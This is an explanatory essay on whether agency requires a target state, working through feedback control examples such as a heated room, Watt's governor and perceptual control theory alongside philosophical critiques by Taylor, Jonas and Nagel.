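# Does Agency Require a Target State? Feedback Control and Action under Constraint

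## What do "agency", "target state" and "constraint" mean here?

Agency is the capacity to do things rather than just undergo them. A goat walking down a hill is doing something, while a stone rolling down it is not. Philosophers, biologists and engineers roughly agree on this, but they disagree about what a system needs to have agency. One influential answer, which spread in the 1940s with cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), is that it needs a target, because to act is to bring about or maintain some condition. Others reply that it can be enough for a system to stay within limits, or to maintain the structures that keep it alive.

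A household thermostat measures the temperature of a room and switches on the heating when it falls below a temperature someone has chosen. The chosen temperature is a clear target state, yet many people hesitate to call the thermostat an agent.

A bacterium swimming toward sugar is a better candidate. It moves under its own power, and its survival depends on where it ends up, but it is not obvious that anything inside it represents a place or sugar level it is trying to reach.

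The last case comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1978). As Carter retells it, a car rolls downhill by gravity alone. The man at the wheel is content with its speed and direction and may never touch the controls. He seems to be driving, although he corrects nothing and perhaps aims at no particular state of the car.

### Where accounts of agency set the threshold

In the loosest sense, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, agency is virtually everywhere, because anything that causes a change acts on something. A narrower sense is more useful, but it is hard to identify from the physics. In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) compare a person who falls off a cliff with a person who dives into the ocean. Only the diver acts, but gravity and air resistance dominate both descents after the first split second, and statistical measures of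 what influences what would hardly distinguish them.

Many twentieth-century philosophers looked for the difference in the diver's mind. On the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, an event is an action if it is intentional under some description. If you turn on the light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something you did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which you did intentionally. The standard theory adds that desires, beliefs and intentions must cause the movement in the right way. A bacterium presumably has no beliefs, so it doesn't qualify as an agent. Davidson thought that the relevant attitudes require language, which would exclude dogs as well.

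Barandiaran and colleagues, who begin with simple organisms, survey definitions from cognitive science and robotics and extract a common core: "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms". They turn this into three conditions. The system must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the active source of at least some of its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by a norm of its own. A kitten warmed by its mother benefits by its own standard but fails the second condition, because the mother provides the warmth. The tremor of a person with Parkinson's disease comes from that person's body but fails the third, because no norm regulates it. A bacterium that steers in a way tied to its own metabolism meets all three. Barandiaran and colleagues deny that a robot does so merely because it performs well by its designer's criteria, and the same reasoning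 would exclude the thermostat. They also quote a looser definition from Russell and Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, which includes the thermostat because it covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving through sensors and acting through effectors.

The thresholds differ largely because each account takes a paradigm case, asks what makes it a case of acting, and turns the answer into a requirement. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from intentional human action struggle to give a positive account of anything more elementary. Frankfurt used a more elementary case to argue against that starting point, and the lecture notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders* set out his steps. Spiders, like people, are sometimes active and sometimes passive with respect to the movements of their bodies, and the contrast is the same in both. Spiders form no intentions,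 so the contrast cannot consist in intention, even for people.

A defender of the standard theory can reject the premise that the contrast is the same, and say that intentional agency is one kind of agency and the spider's is another. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry describes a modest version of the theory along these lines. The two camps then no longer contradict each other about bacteria, but they may still disagree about less familiar candidates. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that only the organism-based notion can show that groups of people, or people coupled to machines, are autonomous agents.

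The philosopher of biology Samir Okasha, whose scheme Moss (2024) summarises, describes a range of concepts of agency, from any motion with an internal source to activity that expresses a prior mental intention. Between these are concepts that involve some norm but no prior mental representation. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different* (2026), Okasha also insists on separating the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they only act as if they were. Agency may also come in degrees. *Agency as Internal Control* (Babcock and McShea, 2024) ties the degree to the number and depth of the hierarchical structures inside the agent that direct it. If so, the answer to whether agency requires a target may differ between faint agency and full human agency.

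The starting point also affects whether agency seems to require a target. Explaining an action by the agent's reasons usually means identifying the agent's goal or intention, so an account that starts from intentional action already includes something like a target. An account that starts from organisms and refers to "goals or norms" leaves open whether agency requires one.

### States, attractors, disturbances and norms

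A system's state space is the set of all possible combinations of values for the variables that matter to it, with each combination treated as one point. A room has a two-dimensional state space if only the temperatures of its air and walls matter, and a cell modeled by the concentrations of ten chemicals has a ten-dimensional one. As the system changes, its point traces a path through the space. When a fixed rule governs the change, we can write the rule as ẋ = F(x), where x is the current point and F(x) gives the direction and speed of movement from there.

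An attractor is a state, or set of states, to which a system returns from nearby starting points. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl ends up at the bottom, so the bottom is an attractor. An attractor can also be a repeating cycle that a system settles into.

A disturbance is an outside influence that would move the variable of interest if nothing opposed it. An open window in January is therefore a disturbance to a room's temperature, even when the heating cancels its effect completely and the thermometer never moves.

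A norm is a standard by which a system's activity counts as success or failure. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Nor has a marble done anything wrong if it sticks to a piece of chewing gum halfway down the bowl. But a bacterium that swims away from the only food in reach has gone wrong, at least by the standard of staying alive. Showing that a system has an attractor therefore doesn't show that it has a norm, and anyone who holds that an organism ought to return to some state needs a further argument. Barandiaran and colleagues look for that argument in the organism's precariousness, meaning that a living system stops existing if it does not keep rebuilding itself. Fulda holds in *Naturalizing Biological Agency* that the goal itself supplies the norm, because a system that has a goal in given circumstances is thereby required to produce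 the means to it.

### Four readings of "target"

The claim that agents pursue targets can mean at least four things.

1. A stored reference value. Something in the system holds a value, something else measures the matching variable, and the gap between them drives what happens next. The dial of the thermostat stands at 20 °C, the sensor reads 18 °C, and the heating comes on.
2. A return state. The system comes back to a certain state after a push, although no part of it stores that state for comparison. The marble in the bowl is an example.
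3. A permitted region. Any state within certain boundaries will do, and the boundaries are all that matters. A visitor who must keep off the flower beds may walk anywhere else in the park.
4. A ranking. Some states are better than others, and the system moves toward the better ones without there being a state at which it would have finished. An investor may want more money however much she already has.

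Robot control makes the idea of a stored reference precise. *Where do goals come from?* (Rolf and Asada, 2014) starts from a formulation in which the robot chooses an action a, such as a set of joint angles, which produces an outcome f(a), such as the position of its hand. The goal x* lies in the same space as the outcome, so one can be subtracted from the other. The squared distance ‖x* − f(a)‖² is zero exactly when the hand is at the goal. Rolf and Asada stress that the robot must also register the effect of its own action in the same terms as the goal, because a goal is useless without an outcome to compare it with.

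A return state involves no such comparison. Turning a dial changes the thermostat's resting temperature without altering the rest of the machinery, whereas moving the marble's resting place means tilting or reshaping the bowl. Definitions based only on behaviour tend to miss this difference. Fulda defines purposiveness as the capacity to attain and maintain end-states across a range of conditions and by different routes. Its signs are persistence (holding a course despite perturbations) and plasticity (changing course to accommodate them). For example, a cheetah chasing a gazelle turns left if the gazelle jumps left. The definition neither requires nor rules out a stored value. The marble still doesn't meet it, because a marble that reaches a ridge will not search for a way round.

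A stored reference and a permitted region both correspond to sets of states. Rolf and Asada define a goal as an equivalence set of world states that an agent desires to achieve by its own action. They use a set because most variables are irrelevant to any given goal. A room can meet a setting of 20 °C with its furniture in any arrangement, for example. In symbols, the thermostat's target is {x : T = 20}, where T is the air temperature. A permitted region would be something like {x : 15 ≤ T ≤ 25}, where the regulated variable itself is free to vary and 16 is as good as 22.

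For organisms, the most important region is the one they must stay inside to survive. In *Viability Space Decomposition*, McShaffrey and Beer (2026) define a model organism's viability region as the set of states in which it is alive. They show that knowing the system's attractors is not enough to determine whether the organism survives, because a path toward an attractor inside the region may cross the boundary on the way, and the organism then dies before reaching the attractor.

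A region alone also does not specify what the system does inside it. *Paradigms of Computational Agency* (2021) describes rules that set only the boundaries within which a software agent makes its own decisions. It treats pursuing a goal as a separate form of decision-making.

Whether a ranking counts as a "target" is disputable. Rolf and Asada say that general improvement, such as increasing one's reward, is not a goal in the narrow sense, because it specifies no value to achieve and so has no definite end. But if the quantity has a highest attainable value, the ranking does define a final state. They also argue that any reward function can be rewritten as a distance from a hidden goal plus correction terms, so the form of a mathematical description does not show which reading is true of the system.

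### Two senses of "constraint"

In one sense, a constraint is a limit that separates permitted or survivable states from those that are not. Limits differ in what happens when a system reaches them. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) contrasts a concrete barrier across a road, which a car cannot pass, with a red traffic light, which forbids the car to continue but does not physically stop it. The limits of survival fit neither description, because an organism can cross them but dies when it does.

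In the other sense, a constraint is a material structure that channels a process while staying unchanged on the timescale of that process. A pipe directs the flow of water without changing, an enzyme speeds up a reaction and comes out intact, and a membrane holds a cell's chemistry together. The definition specifies a timescale because enzymes and membranes wear out over longer periods and the cell has to replace them. Fulda uses the word in this sense when he describes closure of constraints, a network of components that produce and maintain one another.

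The literature often uses "constraint" both for limits on a system and for material structures that channel its processes. Barandiaran and colleagues write of a system's capacity to constrain flows of energy, which is channelling, and elsewhere of the constraints under which a system can survive, which are limits. The two are connected, since a cell with a torn membrane will soon be outside its viable region, but they are different sorts of thing. A limit only rules out states, while a material constraint makes possible some processes that would hardly occur without it. An organism can repair a membrane, but it makes no sense to speak of repairing the temperature at which its proteins unfold. "Agency is action under constraint" can therefore refer to two theories, one about staying within limits and one about maintaining structures.

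### Is a target necessary, and is it sufficient?

A target is necessary for agency if nothing can be an agent without one, and sufficient if everything with a target is an agent. The thermostat bears only on sufficiency. If it has a target but is not an agent, then a target is not sufficient for agency, though it could still be necessary. The bacterium and the driver raise doubts about whether a target is necessary.

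Fulda holds that a target is necessary for agency but not sufficient. Agents are one class of purposive systems, so all of them have goals. Guided missiles and thermostats have goals too, but only derivatively, from the people who designed them. Barandiaran and colleagues propose three conditions for agency, which they hold to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient. One is having a goal or norm. They explain in a footnote that "norm" generally applies to a procedure or limit that a system must respect, and "goal" to a specific reference state, such as getting to a position. They treat the two as equivalent for minimal cases because both capture a condition that a process must achieve. Accepting this equivalence settles whether agency requires a target in the case of bacteria, but a reader who thinks that respecting a limit and reaching a state are different achievements will want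 an argument for it.

Whether a case is a counterexample to "every agent has a target" can depend on what "target" means. Suppose a child keeps a balloon in the air by batting it upward whenever it sinks near the floor. She is plainly doing something, and she can fail at it. If a target is a stored reference value for the balloon's height, she seems to have none, since she isn't trying to hold it at any particular height. If a target is a state the system returns to, she has none either, because the balloon drifts about the room without settling. If a target is a permitted region, she has one, namely everywhere above the floor. If a target is a ranking of states, she has one only in a degenerate sense, because the ranking only places off the floor above on the floor. One could object that she must be storing something, if only the rule that the balloon stays up. Perhaps she is, but that rule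 specifies a boundary, which leaves open whether a stored boundary counts as a target.

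## How does a feedback controller use a target?

### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour in terms of systems that reduce the difference between the current state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth extended this idea to machines, animals and people in a paper.

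In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour by what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring how the object is built. They count any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, including the motion of a thrown stone. Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, which excludes the motion of the stone and of a soaring bird. Active behaviour is purposeful if we can interpret it as directed at a goal, a "final condition" in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is teleological if signals from the goal steer it along the way. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. For example, a cat runs toward where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba, whose behaviour is not predictive, follows whatever it is reacting to.

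Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) give a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism as their example of a machine with a purpose of its own. They exclude clocks, although people design them for a purpose and they run in an orderly way, because a clock doesn't move toward a specific final condition. This reason isn't quite enough. A good clock stays closely correlated with the rotation of the earth, and a heating system, which they would presumably want to include, never reaches a point where it is finished either. The more important difference seems to be that nothing in a clock responds to error, so a clock that is ten minutes slow will stay ten minutes slow.

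In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", negative feedback means that the margin by which an object currently misses its goal controls what the object does next. For example, a torpedo chasing a ship turns when the ship turns. A snake striking at a frog moves too fast for its eyes to correct the strike, so the paper classes the strike as purposeful but not teleological. The paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which seems to contradict the snake example. It explains that signals from the goal must arrive at some time, and the snake receives them before it moves.

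Rosenblueth and colleagues drew part of their evidence that animals use feedback from the way feedback fails. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly, and swing more and more widely until it misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum (a part of the brain at the back of the skull) do something very similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

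They end by equating teleological behaviour with behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This answers one old complaint about purpose, that it makes a future event cause a present one, because the error that guides the behaviour exists now. The philosophers Hans Jonas and Richard Taylor objected that correcting errors does not amount to having a purpose. A more basic difficulty is that the paper leaves aside how machines work inside, so we learn little from it about where in a machine the goal is or what it does there. To find that out, we need a system whose behaviour is simple enough to calculate.

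### A heated room that stops short of its setting

Let x be the temperature of a room in degrees Celsius, T the temperature outside, and r the set point on the dial. Suppose that

dx/dt = −a(x − T) + k(r − x).

The first term is the leak. With a = 0.1 per hour, the room loses a tenth of a degree per hour for every degree by which it is warmer than the street. The second term is the heater, which works harder the further the room is below its setting. With k = 0.9 per hour, it adds 0.9 degrees per hour for every degree of shortfall. Engineers call this proportional control. (Unlike an ordinary thermostat, this one varies its output smoothly, and for simplicity it also cools the room if the temperature rises above r.)

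Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and the dial is set to 20. The room settles at 18.5 degrees, where the leak removes 0.1 × 13.5 = 1.35 degrees per hour and the heater adds 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. It cannot stay at 20 because there is no shortfall at that temperature, so the heater supplies nothing while the leak removes 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 degrees per hour. The room therefore cools until the shortfall is large enough for the heater to match the leak. In general, the resting temperature is (aT + kr)/(a + k), an average of the outside temperature T and the set point r, weighted by the strengths of the leak, a, and the heater, k.

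A proportional controller produces output only when there is an error, so it can make the error small but cannot remove it while the leak continues. If we double k to 1.8, the shortfall drops from 1.5 degrees to about 0.8, and the heater's output hardly changes, from 1.35 to 1.42 degrees per hour. The engineer William Powers remarks in *Living Control Systems* that this looks odd at first, since one might expect a controller that is twice as sensitive to error to act twice as strongly.

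We could also cancel the shortfall with a second heater, set by hand to always add 1.5 degrees per hour. The room would then rest at exactly 20 as long as it stayed 5 degrees outside. If the outside temperature fell to −5, the room would rest at 19, because we chose the second heater's setting for 5 degrees outside.

An integral term makes the correction automatically. Let z be the running total of past shortfalls, so that dz/dt = r − x, and add a third term to the heating:

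dx/dt = −a(x − T) + k(r − x) + mz.

A room that is one degree too cold for two hours adds 2 to z, and a room that is too warm subtracts from it. The temperature can settle only when z stops changing, which happens only when x equals r, so it settles at exactly 20. If m is 0.25 per hour squared, z settles at 6, and the integral term alone supplies the 1.5 degrees per hour that the leak removes. On the night of −5, the room cools at first, z climbs to 10, and the room returns to 20. The heater runs on accumulated past error, so it can keep working when the present error is zero. However, a larger m makes the temperature overshoot and swing around 20 before it settles, and in a system with delays the swings may grow, as they do in the patient with the glass.

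### Two rooms with the same law

Now go back to the proportional heater and put the numbers into its equation:

dx/dt = −0.1(x − 5) + 0.9(20 − x) = −(x − 18.5).

The set point of 20 no longer appears on the right-hand side, and the only temperature left there is the one at which the room settles.

A summer house with no heating, thin walls, a leak of 1.0 per hour and an outside temperature of 18.5 degrees follows the same equation as the room with the thermostat, dx/dt = −1.0(x − 18.5). If both rooms start at 10 degrees, both reach 15.4 after an hour and 18.1 after three. In both, 18.5 is an attractor. Someone who had only the two temperature records could not tell which room had the thermostat.

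In both rooms, a deviation also causes a change that reduces the deviation. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) makes this point about a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open. As the water gets deeper, the pressure at the drain rises and the water leaves faster, until the outflow equals the inflow. That is a negative feedback loop, but few people would say the bath has a goal. So if purpose is negative feedback, "feedback" has to mean more than a tendency to return after a deviation. Rosenblueth and colleagues could exclude the bath and the summer house at an earlier step, because neither supplies the energy for its own behaviour, although a record of temperatures does not show where the energy came from.

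We can tell the two rooms apart by lowering the outside temperature by 10 degrees. The heated room drops from 18.5 to 17.5 degrees when the temperature outside falls from 5 to −5. The summer house drops from 18.5 to 8.5, the same as the air outside it. For each degree of change outdoors, the heated room therefore shifts by 0.1 degree and the summer house by a full degree. In general, this shift is a/(a + k), the leak's share of the total. While T stays fixed, we can learn only the sum a + k from how fast a room settles, and that sum is 1.0 for both rooms. Changing T shows how the sum divides between leak and heater.

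Resistance to disturbance is good evidence of a controller, but not proof. A third room, also without heating, could exchange heat slowly with the street (0.1 per hour) and quickly through a thin wall with a neighbour's flat (0.9 per hour) that stays at 20 degrees. This room would obey the heated room's original equation exactly, with r being the temperature of the neighbour's flat. Its temperature would also shift by the same 0.1 degree for each degree of change outside.

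The third room lacks amplification. Powers describes a control system as one in which a weak error signal governs a much larger flow of energy from a separate supply. There is no signal between the two flats, and the temperature difference drives heat through the wall directly. Powers complains that one prominent cyberneticist took a drop of water sliding down a slope to be an adequate model of purposive behaviour. If amplification matters, he is right to complain, but then we can't tell whether a system is a controller from the equation for x alone, without knowing something about its mechanism.

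### Where is the target in Watt's governor?

In the heated room, we can point to the dial. James Watt's centrifugal governor, which regulated steam engines, is a harder case because no part of it subtracts one value from another. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each holding a metal ball at its end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage from the arms partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine slows too far, the arms sink and the valve opens.

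The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the governor famous outside engineering in 1995. *What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post about his paper, describes how he contrasted Watt's governor with a computational one that an engineer might build today. The computational governor would measure the speed, calculate how much to move the valve, move it, and start again. Watt's governor does not follow this sequence, because the speed and the angle of its arms affect each other at every moment. Van Gelder thought this mutual influence was too close for the angle to count as representing the speed, and he offered the governor as a hint of how minds might work without representations.

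The philosopher William Bechtel disputed this in 1998. *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a later post on the same blog, admits that Bechtel may have a point, although its author had long favoured van Gelder's view. The dispute matters less to the question of targets than it might seem. If the arm angle does represent the speed, then the governor contains a measurement of how fast the engine is going. A target, in the sense of a stored reference, would be a further value, for how fast the engine ought to go.

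The governor does not seem to have a target speed. Its arms hang steadily when cos θ = g/(ℓn²ω²), where θ is their angle from the vertical, ω the engine's speed, ℓ the length of the arms, g the acceleration due to gravity and n a constant for the gearing. Each speed therefore sets an angle, and each angle lets in a certain amount of steam. But the engine runs steadily only if the turning force of the steam equals the resistance of the load. If the engine has to drive another loom, it needs more steam, so the arms must hang lower and the engine must run more slowly. Weinberger shows that the steady speed varies inversely with the square root of a quantity that rises with the load, so a 10 per cent increase in that quantity lowers the speed by a little under 5 per cent.

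The governor is also a proportional controller, so it has the same kind of error as the heated room, which settled 1.5 degrees short of its target. It does not keep the engine at a constant speed, although many descriptions say it does. Its arms move only when the speed changes, and the valve cannot respond to a change in load unless the arms move. According to Weinberger, engineers had no controller that could hold a quantity constant, as a car's cruise control does, until the 1920s.

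Textbook models of the governor contain a symbol for the "desired speed", but Weinberger argues that it corresponds to nothing in the machine. The equations treat the arm angle and steam supply that match this speed as constants, although both would have to differ for every load, and the results are correct only because the two mistakes cancel. He proposes that the governor instead matches the supply of steam to the work through small changes in speed. If an outside force held the speed fixed, the arms would not move and the steam supply would stop following the load.

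He concludes from this that integral controllers have a set point in a way that proportional ones do not, since a device that adds up its past deviations from a value must somehow keep track of that value. The argument works for the governor, but I don't think it works for proportional control in general, because a controller can contain a reference that it never reaches. The dial in the heated room is set to 20 even though the room settles at 18.5, and turning the dial up by one degree raises the resting temperature by 0.9.

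An integral controller doesn't need to store a number either. Bacteria achieve integral feedback using only chemistry, and a modified governor can do it mechanically. Suppose we disconnect the governor's arms from the valve and let a small motor turn the valve instead. The motor opens the valve while the arms are below a scratch on the spindle and closes it while they are above, turning faster the further the arms are from the scratch. Whatever the load, the engine can now run steadily only at the speed that lifts the arms to the scratch. The scratch is the reference, and moving it changes the target without altering anything else. Watt's original device has no such part, so its target can only mean its return state, which depends on the gearing, the arms, the linkage and the load together.

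### Controlling what one perceives

Powers was a medical physicist who had learned to repair gun-pointing control systems during the war. In 1953 he began working with the physicist R. K. Clark, and later the clinical psychologist R. L. McFarland, on a theory of behaviour now called perceptual control theory. In each of its loops, a comparator subtracts the sensor's signal from a reference signal, and the difference, greatly amplified, drives the action.

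The theory's central claim is that organisms vary their actions to control what they perceive. A driver on a windy road keeps her view of the lane steady by constantly adjusting the steering wheel. Powers points out that if she held the wheel still, the car would soon be in the ditch. She doesn't need to know how hard the wind is blowing or whether a tyre is soft, because either would make the car drift, and she corrects the drift.

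A feedback loop controls the perception, here the sensor's reading, rather than the thing perceived. If a warm lamp beside the thermostat in the room with integral control makes it read 3 degrees too high, the reading will return to 20 and the room will settle at 17. A torpedo's steering mechanism presumably compares the direction of the incoming signal with straight ahead, so its reference is inside the torpedo, whereas Rosenblueth and colleagues located the torpedo's goal outside it, in a relation to a ship.

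Yin (2013), in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that Wiener wrongly placed the comparator in the environment, so that an organism receives an error from outside and responds to it. He finds the same mistake in Jeffrey Camhi's textbook account of flies. If an experimenter rotates a striped drum around a fly, the fly turns with it but always lags slightly, so the stripes keep slipping across its eyes. Camhi calls this slip an error signal. Yin replies that the slip is what the fly perceives, and that the fly's brain compares it with a reference of zero.

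When the reference is zero, the two descriptions give the same numbers, since subtracting zero changes nothing. Both predict the lag if the fly is a proportional controller. For example, a fly that turned at nine times the speed of the slip would still have a slip of one tenth of the drum's speed. Yin's correction matters once the reference can change, because the same slip may then require different actions at different times, and we cannot determine which from the environment alone.

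In this theory, references change constantly because loops set them for one another. Powers estimates that the lowest level in the human body has 600 to 800 loops, each controlling the sensed strain in a single tendon. Each loop's comparator is in the spinal cord, and its output is a muscle contraction. In Powers's view, the signal descending from the brain specifies how much strain the sensors should register, and the loop contracts the muscle as much as this requires. People usually think of the signal as a command to contract.

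Yin explains that a higher loop has to act by changing the references of lower loops. If the brain sent a contraction command directly to the muscle without changing the reference, the lower loop would cancel the extra contraction as a disturbance. Several higher loops can share a lower loop, whose reference is then a weighted sum of the signals they send.

The heated room can also be part of a small hierarchy. Someone who wants it to be 20 degrees will notice that it is 18.5 and turn up the dial, then turn it up again, and stop when the dial reads about 21.7. The dial setting is the heater's target, but for the person it is a means of reaching 20 degrees. By adjusting the dial for as long as she feels cold, she also does what the integral term would do.

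The evidence for the theory is strongest for single loops. In one kind of experiment, a person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a moving target. A simulated loop that moves the cursor at a speed proportional to its distance from the target reproduces the person's movements to within about 4 per cent of their range. The theory's claim that higher levels of loops control perceptions of objects, sequences and principles in the same way is much less certain. Nobody has built more than a rudimentary model of these levels, and the theory is not widely accepted in mainstream psychology.

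### What sets the highest reference?

If each loop gets its reference from a loop above it, either the chain goes on forever or some reference has another source. Powers, in outlining the theory, calls the questions about the highest level and their answers obvious, and doesn't discuss them further. Yin argues that if we keep asking why an organism controls something, we arrive at what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called essential variables, such as blood sugar and body temperature, which the organism must control or die. Innate control systems regulate these variables. When blood pressure rises, for example, sensors in an artery of the neck signal the brainstem, where certain neurons have a built-in firing rate. That rate serves as the reference, and the difference between it and the incoming signal alters the heartbeat.

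These inherited references ultimately come from natural selection, because animals with badly wrong ones left fewer descendants. Learning then builds the rest of the hierarchy. When an essential variable strays from its reference, the organism makes random changes to its own control loops until the error shrinks. A newborn baby can sweat when it is too hot, but it can't walk away from a fire until it has acquired loops for perceiving fires and for walking.

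So the chain of targets ends in natural selection, which has no target because it does not compare animals with a reference animal. The theory therefore cannot explain every target by a higher one. Organisms can still have references, since a brainstem can store a value however it got there.

People on hunger strike are harder to reconcile with Yin's view that all of an organism's control systems must somehow serve its essential variables, because a hunger striker's highest goal appears to work against several of them. A defender could reply that the goal came from a learning process that had served those variables in the past. That may be true, but it explains only the goal's origin, and the defender would be conceding that the essential variables no longer determine what the striker pursues.

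Selection against animals whose essential variables cross the limits of survival explains why the survivors stay within those limits. It doesn't establish the theory's further claim that a survivor's body holds a preferred value between them. Researchers have to look for the reference for each variable, as Yin does with the firing rate in the brainstem.

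## Is pursuing a target enough to make something an agent?

A thermostat with an integral term meets every condition of the cybernetic account, yet few people would call it an agent. Critics have been trying to explain what it lacks since shortly after the 1943 paper appeared.

### Does the definition admit too much?

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked the paper's definitions. If any change in an object relative to its surroundings is behaviour, then a still object behaves whenever things move around it, as a lighthouse does when a ship sails past. Taylor also noticed that the paper never defines the "correlation" with another object that makes a final condition a goal. In the ordinary sense, two things are correlated if they have some mutual relationship, so a car that rolls into a tree is correlated with the tree.

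The 1943 paper can exclude both cases, because it counts behaviour as purposeful only if the object supplies the energy for it. But according to Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to Taylor (*Philosophy of Science*, 1950) also allowed for passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. A compass needle swings back to north after a push, much as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl, so purpose in this wider sense seems to require only a state to which the object returns.

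In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had removed some difficulties, but he still doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a machine's behaviour without tacitly relying on human purposes. For example, a torpedo that sinks a ship also uses up its fuel, warms the water and destroys itself, and we may call the sinking its goal only because the navy wanted the ship sunk.

We can answer part of this worry by experiment. The torpedo turns if we move the ship but not if we warm the water, so it is tracking something about the ship rather than the water's temperature. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, describe a homing torpedo that veers toward the sounds of a passing pod of whales and returns to its course once the distraction has gone. But if the torpedo steers by sound, it was doing the same thing throughout, and the whales were a distraction only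 from the navy's point of view. The experiment shows that the torpedo has a target, roughly the source of the loudest noise. It doesn't give us a standard by which chasing whales is a mistake, and Taylor seems to be right on that point.

### Goals that do not exist

Taylor also objected that people look for things that do not exist. Such things cannot send the signals that Rosenblueth and colleagues required from every goal. Lee and McShea recount that the philosopher Israel Scheffler made this objection in 1959, using the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone as examples.

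The best reply is to stop requiring signals from the goal and put the reference inside the controller, as Powers did. Suppose someone sets a thermostat to 40 degrees in a house with a weak heater. The heater runs all winter, but the house never gets above 19 degrees. There is no 40-degree room to send signals, but the difference between the dial setting and the sensor reading keeps the heater on.

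A knight looking for the Grail is harder to fit into this scheme. The thermostat's error shrinks as the house warms from 18 degrees to 19, but the knight cannot measure whether he is getting closer. He can test each cup he finds, and every cup fails. He can also use feedback to stay on the road and avoid castles he has already searched. That explains how he carries out the search, but it is a search for the Grail because of the content of the test, and the theory of feedback explains little about how a test comes to be about the Grail.

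### Jonas and the argument from need

In a 1953 critique of cybernetics, Hans Jonas went further than Taylor, concluding that feedback machines have no purposes of their own. In one argument, he took the 1943 definition literally. If a goal is just a final condition, death is the goal of life, because every organism's behaviour ends in death.

This is a good objection to the phrase "final condition" but a poor one to feedback. Animals reach death from many starting points and by many routes, but they don't correct for things that delay it. If a vet cures a dog of pneumonia, nothing in the dog compensates by bringing on another disease.

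Jonas also distinguished having a purpose from serving one. If a pilot inside a torpedo steers it at a ship, the purpose is hers and the torpedo is her instrument. Jonas denied that a mechanism that steered equally well would acquire a purpose by replacing her, or that the torpedo as a whole would. The torpedo would still serve the purpose of whoever launched it.

Rosenblueth and Wiener had complicated this three years earlier by observing that a weapon could be organised to kill innocent victims, contrary to its designer's intentions (reported in Tugby 2024, *The property of goal-directedness*). Suppose a missile built to hit tanks locks on to ambulances instead and follows them round corners. Nobody wanted that, so the missile's target cannot have come from anyone's purpose. Jonas could reply that the missile has a target without having a purpose, just as a rifle with a bent barrel reliably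 shoots to the left without meaning to. That is consistent, but he then needs to explain what the pilot has and the missile lacks. The story of the replaced pilot is not enough to explain this, since anyone who thinks that a good enough steering mechanism has purposes will deny that the purpose disappeared with the pilot.

Jonas explains the difference in terms of need. A machine still exists when it isn't running, so a torpedo can sit in storage for years without losing anything. An organism dies if it permanently stops taking in and using material. An animal therefore has something at stake in what it does, and it acts out of need or concern.

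The contrast is less sharp than Jonas makes it. Dried seeds and bacterial spores last for years while doing almost nothing, so an organism need not act at every moment. Some machines also have to act. A leaking boat stays afloat only if its pump comes on whenever the water rises, yet nobody thinks the boat is concerned about sinking. A defender of Jonas can answer that the pump doesn't build or repair the boat, whereas an organism makes the parts that keep it going. This is probably the right answer, but it makes the argument depend on self-production rather than on the need to act to survive.

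Even if we grant the contrast, it shows only that feedback is insufficient for purpose. A thermostat and a shivering dog may regulate temperature by loops of the same form, though only the dog has anything to lose. To establish that feedback is irrelevant, Jonas would also have to show that need can produce purposeful behaviour without feedback, which is doubtful. A bonfire depends on fuel as a dog depends on food, but it does nothing different when the wood runs low. A hungry dog looks for food, and to do that at the right times its body must somehow register that it is short of food.

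An agent's needs also don't determine which goal it has. The knight needs food and sleep, but he goes without both to look for the Grail.

### Nagel's two marks

The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel tried to describe goal-directed systems without mentioning needs, intentions or designers. He relied on persistence and plasticity, the two signs that Fulda illustrates with the cheetah and the gazelle. Tugby calls a system plastic if it achieves an outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances within a certain range. Human temperature regulation shows both, with 37 degrees as the outcome.

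The standard counterexample is a ball in a bowl, which seems to have both of Nagel's marks of goal-directedness. A ridge would stop the ball, but a high enough fence would also stop the cheetah, and Nagel requires compensation only within a certain range.

As Lee and McShea explain his view, Nagel excluded the ball by requiring that a disturbance change some parts of the system and that other parts respond in a way that corrects for it. When a ship moves, the angle of the sound reaching the torpedo changes, and a series of parts responds until the rudder has turned. The ball has no such parts. But this condition also admits things that seem no more goal-directed than the ball. Suppose we connect three tanks of water by pipes and pour a bucketful into one of them. The levels in the other two rise until all three are equal again. The tanks have responded to one another and removed the difference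 in level, although nothing was trying to keep them level.

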